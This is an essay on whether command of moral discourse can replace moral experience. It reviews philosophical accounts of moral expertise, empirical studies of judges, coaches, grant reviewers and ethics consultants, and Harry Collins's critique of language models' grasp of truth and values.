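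Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues that philosophers are not moral experts because even a developed moral theory rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. A philosopher who tells someone that promises matter is not telling them anything new. Archard rejects several more familiar reasons for doubting philosophers' expertise, such as their constant disagreement and the difficulty of identifying the good ones. He allows that they have a limited expertise, because only they can work out a set of moral judgments in full. He thinks they should use it to advise and coach others, helping them see for themselves why one judgment is better than another. He does not want anyone simply to defer to philosophers, and many others agree that a person who does the right thing only because an expert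 said so has missed something important.

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, describes more exactly what such a coach might know. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and draws true conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo attributes only weak expertise to philosophers. Joan could help Peter in this way without having nursed anyone. She might point out that if his promise binds him only as long as his father wants it kept, he ought to find out what his father wants now.

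Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, argue that philosophers should stop looking for one kind of moral expert. They cite a survey by Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) of more than four thousand philosophers in almost a hundred countries. Most believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what it was. Almost 40% thought philosophers had better analytical skills in moral matters, and almost 50% thought they also knew better what was right in particular cases.

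On one account, a moral expert is someone who understands moral questions better than most people and can help them reach a sound view. Schaefer and Savulescu say that such a person must be able to reason logically, grasp moral concepts, know the relevant facts, be open to changing their mind, avoid bias, and understand other people's situations. On the other account, a moral expert is someone who reliably acts well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, for example, describe a child who first learns never to lie, then learns the exceptions, and eventually responds well to familiar situations without having to think.

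Bina and colleagues illustrate the second account with Julie, a character invented by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Julie is honest and kind, and she always does the right thing. If somebody asks her why, she may only shrug and say that it would be unkind not to help. She would be a good person to have in Peter's house but less useful to a hospital as a reviewer, because researchers need to know why the committee has turned them down.

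Bina and colleagues think that requiring an expert both to act well and to explain herself would leave too few people to turn to. In their view, communities need people who can help with complicated decisions and people whose conduct is worth imitating, but these need not be the same people. They accept that many of us would distrust an adviser unmoved by her own advice, an objection Cholbi raised in 2007, but reply that skill in judging hard cases is largely separate from good behavior in daily life.

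If they are right, Joan does not have to be unusually virtuous to do any of her three jobs. But it does not follow that moral talk is enough, because even a philosopher who behaves badly has made promises, broken some of them and faced the people he let down. Critics would also expect someone with no moral experience to lack the last of Schaefer and Savulescu's six abilities, understanding another person's situation.

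### Moral expertise on ethics committees

In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) apply Collins and Evans's theory to this dispute. They ask whether moral philosophers who sit on ethics committees are moral experts, and argue that earlier writers went wrong by misunderstanding expertise.

Some philosophers assume that a moral expert would have the authority to tell everyone else what to do, so they deny being one. Priaulx and colleagues found hardly anyone who claims such authority. The exception is Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, a reply to Archard. Gordon believes that others should follow philosophers' moral advice but admits giving no specific argument for this.

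Archard assumes instead that only some people can be experts in a subject. Since ordinary people share the basic knowledge of morality, he concludes that philosophers are not experts in it. Priaulx and colleagues reply that he could just as well have concluded that everyone is an expert.

Collins and Evans's theory allows an expertise to be common, because it defines experts by their tacit knowledge rather than their rarity. Nearly everyone who grows up in Britain learns English by living among people who speak it. Speaking it takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, so it is an expertise in Britain, where it is common, as well as in Italy, where it would be a specialist skill.

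Priaulx and colleagues, like Collins, think that moral judgment is common in the same way. On this account, though, some people have more moral expertise than others, meaning that they are better able to decide what to do with their knowledge of a moral issue.

Committee work requires a specialist form of this ability. Members learn some of it explicitly, such as the regulations and the state of public opinion. The rest is tacit, and Priaulx and colleagues hold that people can gain it only by experiencing what such committees do. Joining a committee is necessary for becoming an expert, but not sufficient. A retired nurse who has served for ten years may therefore be more expert than a newly appointed professor of ethics, who knows more moral theory but may not know how to apply it to the study under review.

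Philosophers can still make a distinctive contribution by telling a committee whether its reasoning is consistent and where a principle would lead. They also contribute tacit knowledge of their discipline, such as which authors to take seriously and which objections tend to recur. The interviews in *Philosophers in research ethics committees* fit this description fairly well. The philosophers interviewed did not regard themselves as ethics experts, by which they seemed to mean people who know right from wrong better than others do. But they broadly agreed that their background gave them useful skills.

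On this account, Joan would begin her hospital work at a disadvantage because she lacks experience of reviewing, rather than experience of nursing the dying. It is less clear whether she could make up for this by talking to committee members. Priaulx and colleagues say that she would have to take part, yet they accept that a person can become fluent in astrophysics by talking regularly to astrophysicists. They do not explain why committees should be different. The distinction between talking and taking part may hardly matter in practice, because committee work consists mostly of talking.

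A bigger weakness is that they offer no evidence that experienced members judge better. In ten years a member might learn which consent forms confuse people and which objections irritate the chair. Both are tacit knowledge of how the committee works, but only the first would help protect Peter.

One of Priaulx and colleagues' supporting arguments is also weaker now that language models converse fluently after training mostly on text. They argue that speaking a language depends on tacit knowledge, because otherwise fluent robots would already surround us and translation software would work perfectly. Either a machine can pick up some tacit knowledge from text, or fluent conversation takes less of it than they supposed. In both cases, we can no longer safely assume that a machine can't learn a skill just because people learn it by immersion. This doesn't settle whether a machine can learn a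 committee's judgment in the same way.

### Noticing what nobody has described

Contributory moral experience might improve someone's judgment in at least five ways. Aristotle describes one in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He advises people to heed the unproved sayings of the old and experienced as much as they would a proof, because "experience has given them an eye".

Suppose Joan visits Peter with a friend who used to be a carer. Peter talks about the promise and his employer. The friend notices that the morphine chart has no entry for last night, and realizes that there is a more urgent problem than the promise. BMJ's *Against ethical experts* (2021) similarly argues that in hospitals, moral theory can obscure both common morality and what a clinician has learned through a hard-won relationship with a patient.

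Joan could learn some of this by talking. After a few years among hospice nurses, she would know to ask to see the chart. But talk can pass on only what someone has already noticed. At the detector in Tokyo, somebody had to think of shaking the tube before Collins could tell Sanders about it. And people like Julie may respond to things they could never describe.

Lacking this ability would hurt the adviser most, because she depends on what an exhausted man chooses to tell her. The reviewer has a written protocol, though it may not mention that the father will be lying in the next room during the interviews. The grader has the easiest task. If one chatbot answer includes a question about the missing dose and the other doesn't, she only has to see why the question matters.

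Some of this advantage comes from being in the house rather than from having been a carer. If Joan's friend had advised Peter by letter, she would not have seen the chart either.

### Knowing what a burden is like

Joan may know that carers sleep badly without knowing what it is like when someone she loves wakes her for the sixtieth night running and all she feels is anger. If so, she may give Peter's exhaustion too little weight when she compares it with his promise.

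The blind people in Collins and Evans's experiments discussed tennis well enough to pass as sighted, which suggests that people can learn a lot about an experience they have never had. But the question about the ball and the line had a factual answer, whereas someone could use all the right words about exhaustion and still give it too much or too little weight in a moral judgment.

Plato gives a better reply. His unjust judge misjudges other people because he assumes they are like him, and a former carer could make the same mistake. If she felt only relief when her mother went into a hospice, she may expect Peter to feel relief too. Joan might know better after listening to fifty carers, some of whom never forgave themselves. Her knowledge would be less vivid than the former carer's, but it would draw on many more people's experiences.

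This works only if carers tell her the truth. A carer asked the company's chatbot whether it was wicked to wish for the end to come. A grader who has never had that wish may think it cold and prefer the answer that gently reproaches the carer. If carers admit to the wish only among themselves, she could read about caring for years and still make this mistake. She would need to spend time with carers, though without having to be one herself.

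The grader and the reviewer are more likely than the adviser to make this kind of error. A reviewer must estimate how much the interviews would distress people she will never meet, whereas Peter can tell Joan directly that she doesn't know what his nights are like.

### Learning from how things turn out

People who make decisions and live with the results can discover that they were wrong. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that someone could learn chess this way, from examples and corrections, without studying theory. Philosophers who think of virtue as a skill say much the same about ethics.

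For a decision like Peter's, though, people may learn more from conversation than from experience. Most people nurse a dying parent only once or twice, and whether Peter keeps his promise or breaks it, he will never see how the other choice would have gone. A hospice nurse may have watched hundreds of families choose, and Joan could learn more from her than Peter will learn from his own decision. Joan would have to allow for bias in what families report, since someone who broke a promise to his dying father has good reason to say that it was for the best.

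The results may also be hard to interpret. A chess player knows when he has lost, but if Peter bitterly regrets choosing the hospice, he may have decided wrongly or he may just miss his father. Bina and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a moral expert's success in the usual way while people disagree about what counts as success.

Joan will probably hear from Peter how things went, but her hospital committee might approve the study and never learn that two carers broke down after their interviews. Like the committee, graders usually judge before seeing the results, since they rank a chatbot's answers before anyone has acted on them. A model judge trained on their rankings may become good at recognizing advice that reads well, whether or not it helps anyone.

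Defenders of the inexperienced judge can answer that follow-up would solve this. Researchers could tell the committee what happened to the carers, and a developer could ask users some months later what they did and whether they would do it again. A judge could learn from these records without living through the decisions. But the records would contain evidence that carers' ordinary conversation lacks, so learning from them would not show that command of moral talk is enough on its own.

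### Giving advice that someone can follow

Joan may reach the right conclusion and still give Peter useless advice. Suppose she tells him to sit down with his father this evening, explain that he can't go on, and ask to be released from the promise. A former carer might know that the father is too drowsy by evening, and that Peter would do better to wait for the morning, when the nurse is there to help.

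Cholbi compares an expert whose advice is unreliable to a chair that nobody can sit on. The comparison also applies to advice that nobody can carry out, however well the adviser justifies it.

Carers talk readily about drowsiness and nurses' visits, so Joan could learn about these in conversation. She could less easily learn that way how hard it is to do what one has resolved to do. Aristotle remarks that knowing how to live does not benefit people who lack self-control, and an adviser who had never failed to keep a resolution might forget how common such failures are. Joan knows this from her own life, whereas a language model's knowledge of it, if it has any, comes from the many people who have written about their failures.

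An adviser can't learn from any of this what Peter in particular can manage, and a former carer who had never met him wouldn't know either. The best defence of the inexperienced adviser is that she can suggest a step, ask Peter whether he could do it, and think again if he hesitates. This won't always work, since tired people are often wrong about how much strength they have left.

The adviser needs this knowledge most, but the other roles need some of it too. A twelve-page consent form may meet every written standard and still be useless to a man who hasn't slept. A grader comparing two finished answers cannot ask the carer anything, and she may reward the nobler answer over the one a carer could act on at three in the morning.

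### Answering for the judgment

If Joan's advice turns out badly, Peter can blame her for it. She will have to explain herself, and she may lose a friend. She is answerable because of her position rather than anything she knows, so she could not become answerable by talking to carers or by nursing a parent. A new committee member who has never nursed anyone is just as answerable for her recommendation as a colleague who has.

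A reviewer does need to be someone whom others can question and reproach, and who minds when they do. Collins's observations of scientists like Barish suggest that this may affect how well she judges. Responsibility could make her more careful, but fear of blame could also make her refuse a harmless study.

Moral experience also matters to the people being advised or judged. Bina and colleagues argue that being able to demand a justification, and to challenge or reject it, is a central part of moral life. A fluent speaker can produce a justification for almost anything. If she has nothing to lose when it proves false, her listeners have less reason to rely on it.

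The best reply is that somebody else can take responsibility. A hospital can take responsibility for its committee, and a company for its model. Peter will answer to his father for his own decision, so he may not need an adviser to take much responsibility, particularly if the adviser acts as the kind of coach Archard describes.

A reviewer's lack of standing is more serious, because the carers in the study did not choose her and will never see her recommendation. They depend on the hospital to know who made it and to insist that she explain it. Responsibility is even harder to trace with a model judge. A carer who gets bad advice from the finished chatbot can complain to the company, but the company may be unable to tell which of the many thousands of training scores led to that answer.

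## Studies of human judges, coaches and ethics consultants

If practice improves judgment, former gymnasts should make better gymnastics judges and former players better coaches. Sport is a good place to test this because teams win or lose, and gymnastics has detailed rules about what counts as a mistake. Moral advice is much harder to score, and studies of ethics consultation have mostly measured outcomes other than its quality, such as how long patients stayed in intensive care.

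In neither field have researchers fully held fluency equal, though some have come near to it.

### Gymnastics judges

In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera published an experiment in which 58 gymnastics judges watched videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves judged it better than those who could not, and Pizzera concluded that judges draw on their own physical experience of a movement when they assess it.

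A later experiment gave a different result. In *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, Pizzera, Möller and Plessner asked 35 judges to score 21 gymnasts on the vault and recorded where the judges looked. Judges with a higher license were more accurate than those with a lower one, but judges who could perform the vault were no more accurate than those who couldn't. The judges who could perform it did look in different places from those who couldn't, and their gaze resembled that of the highly licensed judges, except that they paid more attention to the gymnasts' feet.

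So practice may change what a judge notices without improving her scoring. The former carer who noticed the gap in Peter's morphine chart might still have given him poor advice about it. But the vault experiment had only 35 judges, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from practice.

Watching a movement may also partly substitute for performing it. In an experiment on handsprings, 23 judges and 23 laypeople rated the same vaults. The judges' scores depended on particular moments in the movement, while the laypeople's depended more on its overall form. The researchers concluded that either experience performing a movement or practice watching it can help someone judge it.

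Neither of Pizzera's experiments controlled for fluency. All the participants were judges and so knew the official vocabulary, which makes the comparison fairer than one between gymnasts and the public. But a judge who can do the beam skill has probably spent years in gyms hearing coaches correct other people's attempts at it. She may have learned from the coaches what to look for.

The result for licenses is easier to apply to ethics. A higher license reflects training and experience in judging, which suggests that practice at judging can matter more than practice at the activity being judged. This fits Priaulx and colleagues' view that reviewers learn from serving on committees.

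### Basketball coaches

Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011), in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, compared coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top US professional league, by how well they had once played. A coach is more like an adviser than a judge, since much of the job is telling people what to do. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of 3,296 actions by Pat Summitt, a celebrated college coach, in which 48% of the actions were instruction and 14% were praise.

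The study followed 68 NBA head coaches over the seven seasons from 1996–97 to 2002–03 and divided them into those who had never played in the league, those who had played in it, and those who had been chosen at least once for its annual all-star game.

| Coach's playing career | Coaches | Games won, all seasons | Games won, first season with a team | Team's average before and after the coach arrived |
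|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% | 35.4% | 43.2%, then 41.0% |
| Played, never an all-star | 26 | 48.8% | 39.1% | 42.8%, then 46.3% |
| All-star | 16 | 53.3% | 49.5% | 46.9%, then 49.9% |

Former all-stars won most often, but they also took over better teams. The last column therefore compares each group's teams with their own earlier records. Teams that hired a former player of either kind improved by three or three and a half percentage points, while teams that hired someone who had never played in the league got slightly worse.

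Selection could confound this comparison, because owners choose their coaches and a rich owner can buy both a famous coach and good players. Goodall and colleagues adjusted for each team's spending on players and for lasting differences between teams. Hiring a former all-star raised the share of games won by 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points, depending on which other adjustments they made. They estimated that replacing a coach who had never played in the league with a five-time all-star would lift a typical team about six places in a league of 29.

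They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect which coach a team gets but have no other effect on its results. For example, a coach may prefer to work in the state where he was born, but his birthplace shouldn't otherwise affect how well his team does. The estimated benefit of playing ability was larger with this method, although some of the estimates were less certain.

Goodall and colleagues did not model who becomes a coach. Someone without an NBA career probably has to be unusually good at something else to get the job, which would make the non-players a stronger group and hide some of the benefit of playing. On the other hand, the few all-stars who go into coaching may be the most driven, and their drive could explain their success in both careers. Goodall and colleagues concede that personality may be the cause, but reply that anyone who becomes an NBA head coach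 is extraordinarily energetic, and that coaches with more all-star seasons tended to win more.

The coaches in this study were not equally fluent either. The former players had spent an average of 10.5 years in the league, talking basketball with some of the best players and coaches in the world. Former all-stars still had an advantage in analyses that controlled for years as a head coach and as an assistant, a rough measure of how much professional talk a coach had heard since he stopped playing.

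The length of a coach's playing career predicted winning less consistently than his all-star selections did. This also counts against the idea that the more successful coaches had simply heard more talk, because career length should then have predicted success at least as well as playing ability did. But the result is also hard to explain if experience was the cause, since an ordinary player with a ten-year career has plenty of experience. The all-stars differed from other players in talent, or perhaps in fame.

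Goodall and colleagues suggest several reasons why a great player might become a successful coach. He may understand the game more deeply and devise better strategies. He may also find it easier to get the attention of players who earn four or five million dollars a year, or to attract good players from other teams. Only the deeper understanding would improve his judgment. Similarly, Peter might accept hard advice from a former carer but reject the same advice from Joan. The carer would then be the more effective adviser, even though her advice was no wiser than Joan's.

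Many of the coaches who never played in the NBA may have played at a lower level, so the study compares elite players with less successful ones and perhaps a few people who hardly played at all. The averages are also a poor guide to any one coach. All-stars are a minority among the most successful head coaches in the league's history.

### Grant reviewers

Experience can bring loyalties as well as knowledge. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that scientists reviewing grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health were better informed about projects in their own area, and also more biased. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

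*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft of the same work, describes the method in detail. Li collected almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by how often other scientists cited the papers that the applicant published on the same subject soon afterward. This worked even for rejected applications, because researchers often apply with work that is nearly finished and publish it anyway.

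The committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She kept the total number the same because reviewers tend to cite good scientists, who deserve more grants. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a substantial improvement in the application would have.

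Some of this was favoritism. Li quotes a reviewer describing how a neurotoxicologist on a committee might think: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." But close reviewers were also better at telling which applications in their area would lead to widely cited work. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

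Li's draft includes a simple model of when a committee should listen to someone with an interest in the result. Suppose the committee could get a value of *U* by spending the money elsewhere, and a reviewer gains a personal benefit *B* whenever a project in her area is funded. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above *U*. The reviewer will recommend it if she expects its quality to be above *U* − *B*, so she will recommend some projects that the committee would rather reject. If *B* is small, her recommendation is still useful because she knows more than the committee. If *B* is above a certain level, the committee can learn nothing from her recommendation and should ignore it.

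The same reasoning applies to a former carer on Joan's hospital committee. The committee can still learn from her objections if she is a little too protective of other carers, but it learns nothing about a particular study from her objection if she would object to any study of dying patients' families.

Experience can also bias a judge towards harshness. A 2016 study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues, as reported by the journalist Krisch, suggested that the harshest reviews often come from the reviewers who know the field best. Similarly, a carer who coped without help might be harder on Peter than Joan would be.

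Li's study compares reviewers who work close to a project with those who work further away. All of them were active scientists, so the study does not show that reviewers need to have practiced. Her measure of closeness reflects reading and conversation as much as laboratory work. Collins has cited gravitational wave physicists for decades and would probably count as close to them. The result therefore fits his theory about as well as it fits the view that only practice gives good judgment.

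Her measure of quality also has a weakness, because citations come from other scientists in the field, who may share the reviewers' enthusiasms. The equivalent in ethics would be judging a reviewer by whether other reviewers later agreed.

### What ethics consultants need for certification

Many US hospitals have ethics consultants, who help patients, families and staff who disagree or are unsure about what is right. A family might call one when doctors want to stop treatment but a daughter does not. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) runs a certification program for these consultants, which began taking applications in June 2018.

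ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) requires candidates to have a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience within the previous four years, and then to pass an examination. The experience requirement amounts to about two hours a week over the four years, or ten weeks of full-time work. ASBH's public description of the credential, *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*, claims only that certification affirms "basic competence".

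The certification commission chose the figure of 400 hours so that people in small hospitals could meet the requirement, not because of evidence about how much practice makes a good consultant. Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the commission, explain the choice in *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*. A survey had found that about three-quarters of consultants spent a quarter of their time or less on consultation, and that 58% carried out ten or fewer formal consultations a year. The commission set no minimum number of cases and did not define what counts as a case.

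Antommaria and colleagues admit that there is little evidence linking consultants' degrees or experience to the quality of their work. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* describes a continuing debate about what experience demonstrates competence. But Felicia Cohn, another member of the commission, acknowledges in *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants* that some senior ethicists may feel their many years of hands-on work make a test of basic knowledge unnecessary.

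The examination uses multiple-choice questions, which the commission considers fairer and more reliable than the alternatives. Someone who knew the literature but had rarely met a patient could therefore pass, and the required hours are the main safeguard against this. An earlier scheme, described in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020), came closer to testing practice because candidates submitted portfolios of their consultations for trained raters to assess.

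ASBH asks candidates for practice in consulting, but they need not have been a doctor or a nurse, or have sat beside a dying parent. They will spend most of the 400 hours talking with people who are facing these decisions or discussing their cases with colleagues. In Collins's terms, they gain some contributory expertise in consulting and some interactional expertise in the lives of patients and clinicians. The program accepts that as enough to start work, but this reflects the profession's judgment and doesn't prove that it is enough.

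Some clinicians want ethics consultants to have clinical expertise. *The VALUE Study* reports interviews about the ethics service at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. Of the five interviewees who gave a view on who should be a consultant, three wanted a physician and two would accept someone else with adequate clinical expertise. In almost all of the eleven interviews that discussed training, interviewees favored a grounding in healthcare practice followed by training in ethics, though three interviewees were open to philosophers. These are opinions about consultants, and they may only reflect that doctors find it easier to talk to other doctors.

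Consultants learn little from even long practice if they never find out how their cases ended. *Should Clinical Ethicists Be Informed About Case Resolutions?* argues that they need this information to reflect on their work and improve it. The 400-hour requirement does not ensure that they get it.

### A trial of ethics consultation in intensive care

*Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting* (2003), by Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on whether ethics consultation makes a difference. The researchers randomly assigned 551 patients in the intensive care units of seven US hospitals either to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care. In each case, a conflict over values had arisen about treatment, such as whether to keep the patient on a ventilator.

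Death rates in the two groups did not differ significantly. Among patients who died before leaving the hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days in the hospital, 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses and patients or their representatives who were surveyed, 87% agreed that the consultations had been helpful.

The trial's great strength is random assignment, which rules out consultants having been called to easier cases. The main comparison covers only patients who died. That would be a serious problem if consultation had changed who died, but the similar death rates make this less of a worry.

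It is harder to say whether the consultants gave good advice. Shorter treatment before death is an improvement if the treatment was doing no good or the patient would not have wanted it. But a consultant who was merely good at persuading tired families to give up could produce the same figures. The families' approval is some evidence against this, though people may be grateful to anyone who listens to them. The benefit may also depend on having a conflict to resolve. Andereck and colleagues (2014) routinely offered ethics support to patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, and found no such reduction in treatment.

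The trial shows that people can give useful advice about a situation they have not been through themselves, since few consultants can have been close to death in intensive care. It does not establish the sufficiency claim. To test that claim, the researchers would have needed a third group of patients, advised by equally fluent and practiced consultants who had faced a similar decision in their own families.

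### Lay members of research ethics committees

Committees that review research, by contrast, deliberately include people who lack the usual expertise. In the US, these committees are called institutional review boards, and federal rules require each to have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. One person can meet both requirements. In Britain, at least a third of the members of a health research ethics committee must be lay people.

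This is partly because scientists may overlook risks they have come to regard as normal, and hospital employees may hesitate to turn down research that brings the hospital money. Lay members are also supposed to bring the point of view of the people being studied, and to notice when a consent form makes no sense to anyone outside the field.

Nonscientist and unaffiliated members of research ethics boards seem to contribute most when reviewing consent forms. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 such members of US boards, who commonly saw making these forms understandable as an important part of their role. Some also described feeling intimidated by the scientists or being treated with disrespect. Robert Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of US boards, and found much uncertainty about whom the community members were meant to represent and how boards should choose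 them.

All this evidence comes from what members and their colleagues say about the work. There is some reason to doubt that lay members have made consent forms clear enough. Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003) found that the sample wording US medical schools' review boards gave researchers required, on average, a tenth-grade reading level. At schools that had set their own readability standard, the wording was typically almost three grades above it. Lay members may still have made the forms clearer than they would otherwise have been.

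The case for lay members rests on their outside perspective, though it is easily mistaken for a case for moral experience. A retired accountant who has never taken part in a study or cared for a patient can fill the lay seat, because the rules require only that she not be a scientist or an employee. If she spots a confusing sentence, she does so by reading it as an outsider would. Joan could read the carers' study that way on her first day.

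A carer would bring more specific knowledge and might tell the committee that nobody should telephone in the early evening, when many patients are most restless. The interview studies do not compare carers with other lay members or control for fluency. A new lay member differs from the scientists in experience, command of their language and confidence in speaking up.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

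Ethics professors are as fluent in moral discourse as anyone. If fluency brought moral wisdom in every sense, one might expect them to lead morally better lives than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies. The largest, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), surveyed more than 500 US professors, some of them ethicists, some other philosophers and some from other departments. The questions covered matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother.

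The ethicists expressed stricter views on some subjects but did not behave better overall. The clearest example was eating meat. Sixty percent of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the difference from the other groups was not statistically significant.

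People may lie or forget in surveys, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked some behavior directly. They sent professors emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies. Ethicists and other professors both answered about 60% of the messages.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most subjects. The exception was vegetarianism, on which they held stricter views and reported better behavior. So moral reflection may sometimes change what people do, though not reliably.

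These studies measure minor behavior, and a professor who ignores an email may have a good reason, such as caring for a dying father. The findings still support the distinction that Driver, Weinstein and others draw between judging well and living well. A hospital should not assume that a candidate who argues well about honesty will be honest, or reject good arguments because the person who made them behaves badly.

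Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey does not show that moral judgment needs no experience. They studied ethicists' conduct and did not test whether ethicists gave better advice. Everyone in the survey also had ordinary moral experience, so we cannot infer from the results how someone without it would judge.

Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) did examine judgment, though only in imaginary cases. They gave professional philosophers and other people a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should make no difference to what is right, but it affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's. Philosophers may therefore be better at defending a judgment than at keeping it consistent. Joan could ask an ethicist for arguments about Peter's promise, but she should ask again another day before relying on the verdict.

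### The evidence side by side

| Study | Role | What practice added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzera's beam experiment | Judge | Better scoring by judges who could do the skill | They had probably heard more coaching talk too |
| Pizzera and colleagues, vault experiment | Judge | A different gaze, but no gain in accuracy | Only 35 judges |
| Goodall and colleagues | Coach | More wins, especially for former all-stars | Talent, fame or personality may explain it |
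| Li | Grant reviewer | Closeness to the field brought better information and more bias | Every reviewer was an active scientist |
| Schneiderman and colleagues | Ethics consultant | Not tested | Compared consultation with usual care, not one kind of consultant with another |
| Sengupta and Lo; Klitzman | Lay committee member | Not tested | Relied on interviews |
| Schwitzgebel and Rust | Ethics professor | Not tested | Measured conduct, among people who all had moral experience |

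## Collins's tests of language models

A language model can show how far command of moral discourse can replace moral experience only if it has that command. Although Collins has argued for decades that talk can substitute for practice, he thinks language models have no moral compass and that even in science they lack the understanding experts share.

He sees no contradiction in this, because even the strong interactional hypothesis was about people who join a community's conversation, and a model has only read what communities wrote down. Collins thinks models succeed because they come closer than earlier programs, which followed rules written by programmers, to human socialization, the process by which people absorb the ways of a society. But he thinks they miss the most important part of that process.

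### Learning what truth is

Collins divides socialization into three stages. Small children learn to speak at home, where they also pick up their first moral concepts. At school they learn to write, and in higher education or an apprenticeship they learn the language and skills of a specialty. A language model skips the first stage and starts most of the way through the second, with writing.

Collins suggests that people learn what truth is in that first stage. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If she called it a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name things, and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. A child who grasps that the object really is a rattle has the basic idea of truth, and Collins regards telling the truth as the first step toward a moral compass. He says that this is speculation.

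Small groups of research scientists resemble families in this respect. They meet face to face, trust one another and are careful about admitting strangers, because they cannot develop a new idea while everyone uses the words differently. They must also be honest with each other about what they observe. Collins concludes that a good upbringing is narrow and keeps most of the world's opinions away from the learner until she has something to judge them by.

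The internet lacks this protection. A family with unusual values tends to remain isolated, and other families do not reinforce what it teaches. Online, people with fringe views are often the most active, and they can attract followers and even get rich. A model might learn how often people express a value, but Collins doubts that frequency shows whether the value is central to a society or marginal.

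Collins uses this to explain why ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books he had supposedly written. One didn't seem to exist, one had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. A person who did this knowingly would be lying, but Collins thinks ChatGPT wasn't, because it had no concept of truth.

Collins, Thorne and two colleagues extended the argument in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they think people learn early in life when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without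 a reliable basis. This would be a serious fault in an adviser. If Peter asks how much morphine his father can safely have tonight, Joan should tell him to ring the nurse.

### The newborn who can read

Collins uses a thought experiment to question whether a model's inventions come from its lack of consciousness, as many people would say. Suppose a baby could read from birth, and its only introduction to the world was the internet. Collins thinks the baby, though conscious, would form no stable picture of the world, because nobody had told it what to read and what to ignore. If so, the lack of an upbringing would cause trouble even for a conscious mind.

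Nobody can run this experiment, and Collins assumes the result he needs. His explanation of why models write good English also suggests a different result. He says a model can learn fluency from the statistics because nearly everyone who writes online is fluent. The model uses the word "rattle" correctly even though no parent ever showed it one. If people agree about basic morality nearly as much as they agree about grammar, a model could learn basic morality from text too. Collins himself remarks that basic moral categories are probably common to many societies.

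His best reply is that people break moral rules much more often than grammatical ones. Online insults, for example, are usually grammatical. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, say that in everyday discourse the less desirable material is nearly as common as the respectable kind. But people also condemn insults online, often directly underneath them. A model could learn from this that people are cruel and that they think cruelty is wrong. It would still need some further reason to base its advice on the condemnation rather than the cruelty.

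### Correction as an upbringing

Developers try to supply that reason by training models on human feedback. Collins calls the people who do this "surrogate parents". OpenAI, for example, sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a company in Kenya, where workers labeled the toxic ones.

Collins objects that this correction is unreliable. OpenAI admitted in its report on GPT-4 that the model could still produce hate speech or help someone plan an attack. He also asks who chooses the values, and thinks the wealthy founders of AI companies currently do.

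Still, feedback seems to count as socialization, since parents correct children too. Collins accepts that people go on learning from correction, but says they already have truth and consistency to build on. His argument therefore depends on these foundations coming before the corrections, and he offers no evidence that a machine must learn in that order.

Collins could define interactional expertise as something a learner can acquire only by joining in a community's life. Today's models would then lack it, however well they advised anyone, and Peter would have no reason to care. If the term instead means command of a community's talk, researchers can test for it, and experiments on models' moral advice are more relevant than how the models were trained.

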